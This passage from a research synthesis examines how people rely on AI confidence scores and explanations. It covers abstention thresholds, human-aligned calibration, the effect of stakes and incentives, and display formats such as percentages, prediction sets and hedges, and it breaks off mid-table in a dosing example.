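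Alternatively, ordinary software outside the model can apply the threshold by withholding any answer whose confidence is too low. When Wang and colleagues did this using the models' own stated confidence, all ten models they tested on Humanity's Last Exam scored better under high penalties. GPT-5-mini's normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But none of the ten rose above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time. Their stated confidence was too inflated for the threshold to work properly.

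Terven and colleagues had more success by training a separate scorer to judge whether answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, were right. On trivia questions from the same collection as the training questions, the system answered 31% of questions instead of 20%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a different set of questions, it still did worse than always abstaining. Moon had a similar problem with a threshold set on one collection of questions and applied to another. An outside threshold lets the team control when the system answers, but, as with temperature scaling, the team has to set it on cases like those the system will handle in use.

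### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

Even if a tool's scores are well calibrated, a person may not be able to make the best decisions with them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for yes-or-no decisions in which the person also has their own view.

Imagine a doctor deciding whether to treat each of 600 patients. An AI gives a probability that the patient will benefit, and the doctor has low, medium or high confidence of their own before seeing it. The patients fall into six groups of 100, and the table gives the share of each group that would in fact benefit.

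| Doctor's own confidence | AI gives 50% | AI gives 60% | AI gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | no patients |
| High | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The AI's scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients given a score of 50%, half would benefit, and the other two scores are equally accurate. The doctor's confidence is sensible too, since the share who benefit rises from 30% to 60% to 70% as the doctor becomes more confident. If treating a patient needlessly is as bad as failing to treat one who would benefit, the doctor should treat the three groups at 90% and nobody else. This rule gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients.

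But to do this, the doctor would have to treat patients to whom the AI gives 60% when moderately confident and refuse to treat them when highly confident, which hardly anyone would do. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person who treats a patient at one level of confidence will also treat if either they or the AI become more confident. Under this assumption, the doctor does best by treating four groups, including the one in which only 30% benefit, and makes the right decision for 440 patients. This happens because the AI's 60% is an average over two very different groups, which only the doctor's own confidence distinguishes.

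Their remedy is human-aligned calibration, which requires that the true chance of a benefit never falls when both the AI's confidence and the person's rise. One way to do this is to calibrate the AI's scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would then give 30% instead of 60% to the patients about whom the doctor felt most confident, and the doctor could simply treat every patient scored above 50%. The product would have to ask for the doctor's confidence before showing the AI's, and the developers would need enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence.

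Limited evidence suggests that aligning an AI's confidence with people's own confidence matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed about 15,000 judgements by 471 people on four tasks, such as naming the city in a photograph. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the city task, where the AI's confidence was almost perfectly aligned with theirs. The tasks differ in many other ways, so alignment may not explain the result, and the researchers advise caution.

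Alignment should also make good decisions easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best policy is to compare the AI's confidence with a threshold that depends on the person's own confidence. If the person has three levels of confidence and the AI has ten, the person has to learn three thresholds instead of the right choice for each of 30 combinations. The proof assumes that the person finds out after every decision what the right choice would have been, which many professionals never do.

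### A provisional design for each combination

Designers can use the action threshold as a starting point for matching an interface to a decision. In the table below, confidence is high if it is above the threshold for that decision, so 97% is high for the song but low for the dangerous drug.

| Confidence and risk | Explanation | Confidence display | User control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
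| High confidence, low risk | None unless the user asks | None | The system acts and the user can undo it | The system learns from skips and undos |
| Low confidence, low risk | A few words on how the options differ | Several options instead of a number | The user picks one | The system learns from the choice |
| High confidence, high risk | The main facts behind the output, with a quick way to check them | The score, with how often such scores have been right | The user confirms before any step that is hard to undo | The user learns the outcome, and experts review a sample |
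| Low confidence, high risk | The evidence for and against, and what the system lacks | A plain warning that the output needs a check | The user decides first or passes the case to an expert | The user learns the outcome, and experts review every error |

Under the formula, a high-risk decision above its threshold needs no check. The table still has the user confirm it because the formula assumes an accurate confidence score, and a small error in the score can put a dose on the wrong side of the 99.95% threshold. The confirmation helps only if the user can detect a wrong dose.

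This table is a design hypothesis. The arithmetic supports checking more when the risk is high or the confidence is low, but only experiments with users can show whether they understand a confidence score, whether an explanation helps them find errors, and whether they check more carefully when more is at stake.

The table is consistent with much of the advice in Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the People + AI Guidebook for product designers. When confidence is low, the chapter recommends offering several alternatives and, if the stakes are high, prompting users to check the output. It advises against showing confidence that would not affect the decision, and illustrates this with the difference between 85.8% and 87%. That difference should not change what a user does about the song or the dangerous drug, because neither threshold lies between those numbers. A difference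 between 99.9% and 99.97% would matter for the drug, although it looks much smaller.

Google PAIR gives no rule for where low confidence begins, and some of its advice aims to increase trust rather than calibrate it. It suggests automating more when trust is high or the risk of error is low, but high trust may be misplaced. It also recommends explaining high-confidence predictions to strengthen trust, which could make users more willing to accept the wrong ones.

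Two of its examples differ in whether the explanation helps the user check the app's output. A navigation app need not explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but it should tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. The driver then knows what could be wrong with the estimate and can look up the traffic elsewhere. A running app should tell a user recovering from an injury that it chose a route because the ground is flat and even. This gives the runner a reason to follow the advice but doesn't help them check whether the route is flat.

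## How people rely on AI when more is at stake

Designers can use the action threshold to decide when a check is worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that users check well. Users don't reliably check better when an error would be serious, although many people assume they will. In several experiments, people spent longer on decisions when the stakes were higher, but they often caught no more of the AI's errors, and in one experiment they accepted more of them.

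### More time, but not better reliance

In an early test, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, had 211 people play a game in which they decided which of 12 mushrooms to eat, with advice from an AI that was 96% accurate in one round and 60% accurate in the other. Eating two poisonous mushrooms killed the player's character in the high-risk version, while in the low-risk version eating three made the character ill. Players in the high-risk version reported less trust in the less accurate AI (2.93 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.98) and were less willing to let it decide for them, but they followed its advice about as often (79% of the time, compared with 81%). With the more accurate AI, risk made no significant difference to trust or behaviour.

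Some players also saw which features of the mushroom had most influenced the AI's advice. They reported more trust in both the good AI and the poor one. De Brito Duarte and colleagues warned that explanations can create trust that a system has not earned. But these players acted more sensibly than their ratings suggest. They followed the good AI 93% of the time and the poor one 75%, while players without explanations followed each of them 84% of the time.

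Nobody in the mushroom game lost anything real. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, added money and a more frightening story. The 52 participants looked at "X-rays" of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided which ones had an invented bone disease, defined by at least two symptoms. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images again in a different order, with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. Johnson told 24 participants that the disease was mild and that their £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, saw a warning on the screen, and stood to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone got £4.50 in the end.)

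Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to be more accurate and to overrely less on the AI. With the AI's help, this group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Median RSR (how often people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong) was 0.33 in the raised-stakes group and 0.42 in the other. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The two groups were about equally likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer.

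The extra time does not seem to have helped. In the low-stakes group, the odds of resisting wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. In the raised-stakes group, time made no difference, because the two estimates multiply to an odds ratio of about 1 (3.09 × 0.32). Johnson, however, describes participants in this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

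This experiment was small and may not have made participants feel that more was at stake. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so either the story and the money had little effect or the ratings had no room to rise. The bonus also depended on overall accuracy, so a single wrong diagnosis had little effect on it. The result is weak evidence that higher stakes cause overreliance, and it doesn't support the idea that they correct it.

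*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found a similar mismatch between effort and results in a larger experiment. Its 302 participants did the task that Schemmer and colleagues had used, spotting fake hotel reviews. They always earned 50 cents for a right answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. The threat of a loss made them spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on their second, after they had seen the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. RSR fell by about 6% among participants who got no explanations. It stayed the same among those who saw the AI's key words highlighted, and they accepted more of the good advice.

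### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can also abstain. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI changes how often people abstain. Participants could decline to answer any question. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, because the language model used in the experiments almost always got these wrong.

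In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, but the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining. These are the results of the experiment that reminded them of this before every question:

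| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. They also abstained more, but still far less than people without AI. When Marcoccia and colleagues stated the payment rule only once, at the start, the rule had no significant effect on abstention. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised abstention from 1% to 7%.

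Under this payment rule, a person should answer only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the table, people without AI would lose 50 cents per 100 questions and people with AI would lose $6. Someone who always said "I don't know" would lose nothing. Language models also rarely decline to answer, so they can easily give a wrong answer that the user then accepts.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but it could have been sensible from the participants' point of view. Newer models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so a person used to them might reasonably expect a right answer. No one has tested how much people abstain when the AI is usually right.

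### When incentives helped

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. People could consult a chatbot that was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of the chatbot. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice,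 and when the chatbot was wrong they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

Shaw and Nave gave participants the money and the feedback together, so their study can't show which one helped. Jones and colleagues found that feedback alone can matter a great deal when a chatbot is always right or always wrong. In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot's errors came at random, so participants couldn't use feedback to predict which answer would be wrong next. They could only learn from it that the chatbot made many mistakes, which may have been reason enough to check.

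Higher pay can reduce overreliance even without feedback, though. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), 114 people tried to find the exit from large mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when they could earn 50 cents, although nobody told them which answers were right.

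Serious decisions are often urgent too, and deadlines make people less accurate. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice no more often than they did without a deadline (72.3% compared with 74.6%), but they tended to follow its right advice less often. Haduong and Smith also set a 30-second limit, and people rushed, finishing in 20 seconds on average. Those given a language model's written explanation became worse at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

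### Why the studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that higher stakes make people try harder, which helps only if they can find the error. Anyone can check a maze by tracing the path, and many people can solve a reflection puzzle if they think again, but confirming that a hotel review is fake is much harder. Johnson suggests that the block creatures were so complicated that participants were unsure of their own judgement and, under pressure, deferred to the AI.

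In terms of the action threshold, higher stakes make an error more harmful but do not increase the share of errors that a check catches. A red warning that a drug is dangerous may make a pharmacist look at the dose for longer, but it gives them nothing to check the dose against.

Reliance also depends on how difficult a task is and what makes it difficult. In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied more as mazes got larger. Yet the bonus reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which people can check with enough effort. Effort helps less when someone lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes this point about novices, who may accept wrong answers because they can't evaluate them, not because they trust the AI too much.

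This explanation fits the film questions less well, because people can't work out a detail such as a hairstyle by thinking harder. But people without AI got more than a quarter of the answers right, so some of them must have remembered the films or guessed well. Payment may have helped by making people stick with their own answers. Some may also have looked up the answers, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record this.

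Johnson also suggests that someone who fears being blamed for a serious mistake may prefer to follow the AI in order to share the responsibility. If so, people would defer most when their own judgement matters most, even if they could have found the error themselves. None of these experiments measured whether participants felt less responsible when they followed the AI. The maze results offer little evidence either way, because nobody gets blamed for choosing the wrong exit.

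The experiments compared here differ in many other ways, including the size of the payments and how the researchers measured reliance. A better test would vary both the stakes and the ease of checking within one task. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to this. They found that drawing the AI's path on the maze for some participants reduced overreliance, as did offering a larger bonus. But they reported the two effects separately, so it isn't clear whether the bonus worked better when checking was easier.

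### Can small payments stand in for real harm?

Researchers can't put patients at risk to study how carefully people check a dose, so they pay participants for correct answers instead. They seldom explain the amounts. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI, and found that researchers mostly set bonuses by rule of thumb. Only 12 of the papers discussed how the payments might have affected the results.

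Larger payments might not change much. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems to solve without AI, and offered some of them up to $1.30 and others up to $130, more than a month's income. The larger sum made students take about 40% longer, but it didn't significantly change their error rates in five of the six tasks. Economists and students whom the researchers surveyed had predicted an average improvement of 25%.

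Performance improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Shaw and Nave took their puzzles from this test, so the benefit they found may be unusually large for a reasoning task. Enke and colleagues suggest that money makes people rely less on their first intuition, which is what the test requires, but doesn't give them the skills that harder problems need.

The Nairobi results make it less likely that low pay alone explains what went wrong in the AI experiments. But even a bonus as large as $130 is different from real harm. If a pharmacist misses a wrong dose, the patient gets hurt, and the pharmacist may have to explain to a family or a court why they followed the AI. A pharmacist who overrides a correct dose may have to explain that too, and these experiments don't show which prospect would influence pharmacists more.

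## How to show confidence to users

A pharmacist who is willing to check doses still needs the screen to show which ones need checking. A dosing tool could show a percentage ("97%"), a label ("high confidence"), several possible doses, or a sentence such as "I'm fairly sure the dose is 5 mg". These formats give the user different information, and people misread each of them differently.

| Format | What the user learns | Action it suggests | Likely misreading |
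|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | How often outputs with this score are right | Compare the score with the action threshold | 90% is safe, whatever the risk |
| Category, such as "high" or "low" | Which band the score falls in | Whatever the designer attaches to that band | "High" means right |
| List of alternatives | What else the system considered | Choose between them | The right answer must be on the list |
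| Prediction set with a coverage guarantee | Which answers remain plausible at a chosen error rate | Investigate the answers in the set | The guarantee applies to this particular set |
| Hedged wording | Roughly how doubtful the answer is | Look at another source | An answer without a hedge is right |
| Marks on words or claims | Where in the answer the doubt lies | Check the marked parts | The unmarked parts are right |

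Even a precise percentage is hard to use without context. Google PAIR warns that novices may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. A music app might also puzzle someone by rating a song they have played many times as a 97% match instead of 100%.

Showing confidence as categories spares users the arithmetic, but the designer has to choose the cut-offs. Google PAIR advises telling users what to do at each level. For a dosing tool, the cut-offs could come from the action threshold, so that a dose at 97% confidence would be labelled "check before giving" for a dangerous drug and "no check needed" for a vitamin.

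A list of alternatives prompts people to use their own judgment. But if a product suggests that a photo might show New York, Tokyo or Los Angeles, users can't tell from the list how likely it is to show somewhere else.

### Better reliance without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment that later studies often cite. For each case, 72 participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. In each of these, they answered alone, saw information from an AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

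Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues chose this wording because people understand frequencies better than probabilities. The scores were well calibrated, and participants saw equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

The researchers measured trust by what people did, so they were measuring reliance. Without confidence scores, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same among participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer.

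But final decisions were no more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI 75%. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so the extra switching affected few cases. When it was unsure, they were unsure too. If the AI is right in 55% of its low-confidence cases and the person in 50%, someone who learns to reject the AI's answer in those cases will do slightly worse than someone who always accepts it.

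Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status from it and telling them it was hidden. This made little difference to trust or accuracy. In testing, the AI was right 83% of the time without marital status and 84% with it, so knowing this extra fact gave participants little advantage.

Participants in the experiment could choose only between their own answer and the AI's, but a pharmacist who sees a low score can look up the dose or phone the prescribing doctor. The experiment suggests that confidence scores help only if the user can find a better answer elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless.

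Zhang and colleagues also tested local explanations, which explain a single prediction. Nine more people saw a bar chart of how far each fact moved the AI's prediction towards a high or low income. The researchers hoped that a chart with no strong bars would alert people to an uncertain prediction. But people switched about equally often at every confidence level, as those without explanations did, and their decisions were no more accurate. Each group in this comparison had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

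### How a prediction set works

A conformal prediction set is a list of answers that gets longer when the system is less certain and includes the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. Both Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, and Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual way to build one. For the program that examines photographs of moles, it would go like this:

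1. The developers collect cases with known answers that they did not use in training, say n = 99 moles.
2. For each mole they compute a score, s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the program gave to the right answer. A high score means that the program thought the right answer unlikely.
3. They choose an error rate α, say 10%, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so they take the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
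4. For a new mole, the program lists every answer for which 1 − p is no higher than 0.85, in other words every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

If the program gives a new mole 63% for "harmless", 23% for "suspicious" and 14% for "unclear", the set of possible answers contains "harmless" and "suspicious". If a mole gets 90% for "harmless", the set contains only that answer. If the percentages are 40%, 35% and 25%, it contains all three.

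If the new mole comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the lowest 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds however bad the program is, but a bad program needs larger sets to meet it.

The 90% is an average over many moles and many possible calibration samples. It does not mean that this patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Sets might include the right answer 95% of the time for pale skin and much less often for dark skin. Hullman and colleagues report that researchers sometimes call the guarantee "personalized" even in published work. Developers can extend the guarantee to groups they specify in advance, but this takes more data. If the moles in a new clinic differ from those in the calibration data,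 the guarantee no longer holds.

The set also doesn't rank its members. A doctor who sees "harmless, suspicious" can't tell that the program assigned one almost three times the probability of the other. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways people use sets: some form their own view and check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the answers in the set. A cautious doctor could also prepare for the worst answer listed by referring any patient whose set includes "suspicious". That makes sense for a possible cancer, but not for choosing songs.

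Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets with 450 people. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some participants had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and the rest saw conformal sets that included the right answer about as often as the top three did. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers.

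On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than both people given no help and people shown three answers. They did best when the set contained a single answer. They weren't consistently faster, perhaps because it takes time to consider the answers in a set.

People with sets were still less accurate than the model's own top answer on two of the three tasks. For emotions they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers and 67.2% for the model. On the photographs, people did better than the model, but the sets tended to make them worse at recognising the kinds of object the model often got wrong. The experiment shows that varying the length of a list is better than fixing it, but it didn't compare sets with a single answer and a percentage.

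### What people infer from prose

Chatbots usually give neither a percentage nor a set of possible answers, so people have to judge how reliable an answer is from the way it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. The researchers asked 301 people to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each was right. They took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

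The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, not much better than guessing. Their estimates were also less calibrated than the models' confidence, and mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made this worse. In a second set of experiments, answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase). They seem to have treated length as a sign of quality.

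These experiments also varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", regardless of the model's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This analysis only simulates a product with matched wording, but it suggests that much of the problem lies in how the answers are written.

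However, matched wording didn't help people answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, people learned when to doubt the AI but didn't have better answers of their own.

The exact wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But reliance differed by 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which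 sound almost the same. A team that maps confidence scores to phrases would need to test each phrase on its users.

### Does "I'm not sure" make people check?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the same answers began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

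| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI (agreement by coincidence) | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. The two kinds did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results do not show that first-person hedges work better, although they are often read that way. Impersonal hedges had the clearer effect on individual answers, where they cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. People who saw first-person hedges were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers, so they may have become more careful about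 all of them.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging helped anyway, probably because the AI was wrong half the time, which gave people good reason to check every answer. But it only raised their accuracy to about that of people who had no AI. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly waste people's time or lead them to reject right answers.

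First-person hedges reduced overreliance, but they also made people want to use the system less. A company that chooses its wording by how much users like the product would therefore tend to remove them.

### Marks on words and steps

A single score or hedge can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. A model might assign high confidence to the claim that listeria is dangerous in pregnancy but low confidence to its list of cheeses that carry it. Designers can highlight doubtful words or score each claim separately. Researchers have tried highlighting in programming tools and AI search.

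In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail in uncertainty displays. They gave 192 people eight medical questions and GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. The first group saw no uncertainty information, and the second saw one score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red, based on token probabilities. People could follow the answer's links or search the web before deciding.

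| | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole-answer score | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Scores for each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

Shading the words a model was uncertain about significantly increased agreement with the AI, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. One possible reason is that readers take unshaded text as verified, even though a model can be certain of a wrong word. Some participants said the shading showed them where to look, but opinions were divided.

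Confidence scores for each step didn't raise agreement, but they reduced outside checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". People who saw the scores were also less confident in their own answers than those who didn't, which makes it more worrying that they checked less.

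None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Poor scores may be part of the reason, as the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good scores. The diagram also contained arguments as well as scores, so its effect may have come from the arguments rather than its level of detail. These results don't show that all step-level scores discourage checking, but a product team that adds such scores should measure whether users still open the sources.

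### When the displayed score is wrong

Users rarely notice that a confidence score is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI noticed that its scores were too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that they were too high.

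| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of its advice. They accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and rejected more right answers from the underconfident one. Unlike the people in the income experiment, these participants made better decisions when the scores were accurate, perhaps because they recognised some cities that the AI did not. But Li and colleagues had no group without scores, so their experiment shows the harm of inaccurate scores more clearly than the benefit of accurate ones.

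In a second experiment with 126 other people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters of participants then recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones and did no better overall. Besides discounting the confidence scores, they had come to doubt the AI's answers, which were as accurate as ever. A warning label is therefore a poor substitute for recalibrating the scores, although people may learn to correct them with longer practice.

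### Should a product adjust the number?

Even an accurate percentage may not have the effect it should. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher. A common formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

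With γ = 0.71, a value fitted to Americans' survey answers, people weigh a stated 90% as if it were about 79% and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this formula in reverse before displaying a score. If people treat 90% as 80%, the product should show 90% when the true figure is 80%. The researchers tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. People's decisions followed the AI's predictions more closely when the researchers calibrated the scores and then adjusted them this way. Calibration alone made almost no difference, and neither change affected how much people said they trusted the system.

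People can follow predictions more closely without making better decisions. Nizri and colleagues compared trust ratings and the correlation between predictions and decisions, but neither measure shows whether people cancelled the right picnics or approved the right loans. They also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's final answers more accurate, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite. Exaggeration might help people who would otherwise ignore good advice and harm those who already follow AI advice too readily, but a product usually can't distinguish between the two groups.

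The best argument that an adjusted number is honest is that communication should be judged by what the listener understands. If "80%" leaves people thinking 70%, a different number might give them a truer picture. But the formula describes how people choose, which isn't necessarily what they believe. Nizri and colleagues themselves mention a couple who move their wedding indoors because of a 30% chance of rain. The couple may understand 30% correctly and hate the idea of a wet wedding, in which case changing the number to alter their decision would be manipulation.

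An adjusted number also misleads anyone who takes it literally. The formula would show a dose that is 90% likely to be right as about 97%. If the rule is that the vitamin needs no check above 95%, staff would then skip a check they should make. Anyone who kept records would find that doses shown at 97% were right only 90% of the time, and might start to doubt the tool's answers as well as its scores.

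Designers who present an adjusted figure as the probability of being right are making a false statement, even if they mean well. They can influence decisions honestly by showing the true figure next to a recommendation, such as "Right 90 times in 100. Check before giving." Users can then distinguish the estimate from the designers' judgment about risk.

### When to show no confidence

A confidence score is clutter if it wouldn't affect anything the user could do, as with most song recommendations. It is also clutter if the system can act on the score itself, for example by sending every dose recommendation with a score below a threshold to a pharmacist. The pharmacist then needs to know what to check, and the score may add little.

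It is also better to leave out a score that nobody has tested on cases like the user's. Google PAIR warns that a misleadingly high score can lead people to accept a result blindly, and the city experiment suggests that few would notice the error. A score that is almost the same for right and wrong answers should also be left out, even if it is well calibrated.

Removing the confidence score doesn't stop people from judging how reliable an answer is. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers saw no scores but still overestimated the accuracy of multiple-choice answers, more so when the explanations were long. This hardly matters for a song recommendation, but a dosing tool without a reliable score should show a warning that it can't estimate how likely the dose is to be right and that someone needs to check it.

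## When explanations expose errors and when they hide them

An explanation may give people something to check a dose against. If the tool shows that it multiplied a child's weight by 10 mg per kilogram, a pharmacist can look up the rule and redo the calculation in seconds. This lowers the verification cost (k in the action threshold) and may raise the share of errors that the check catches (d). But an explanation can also make a dose look well founded without making it easier to check. People then accept more doses, both right and wrong, and d falls. The pharmacist in the earlier example caught 24 of the 30 wrong doses in every 1,000, or 80%. If a convincing paragraph beside each dose lowered that share to 60%, six more wrong doses in every 1,000 would reach patients.

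### One wrong dose, four explanations

Suppose a 12 kg child has a mild infection. In this invented example, the right antibiotic dose is 10 mg per kilogram, or 120 mg. An AI tool recommends 240 mg because it has applied the rule for severe infections, 20 mg per kilogram. It could explain that dose in several ways.

| Explanation | What the screen shows | Could the user spot the error? |
|---|---|---|
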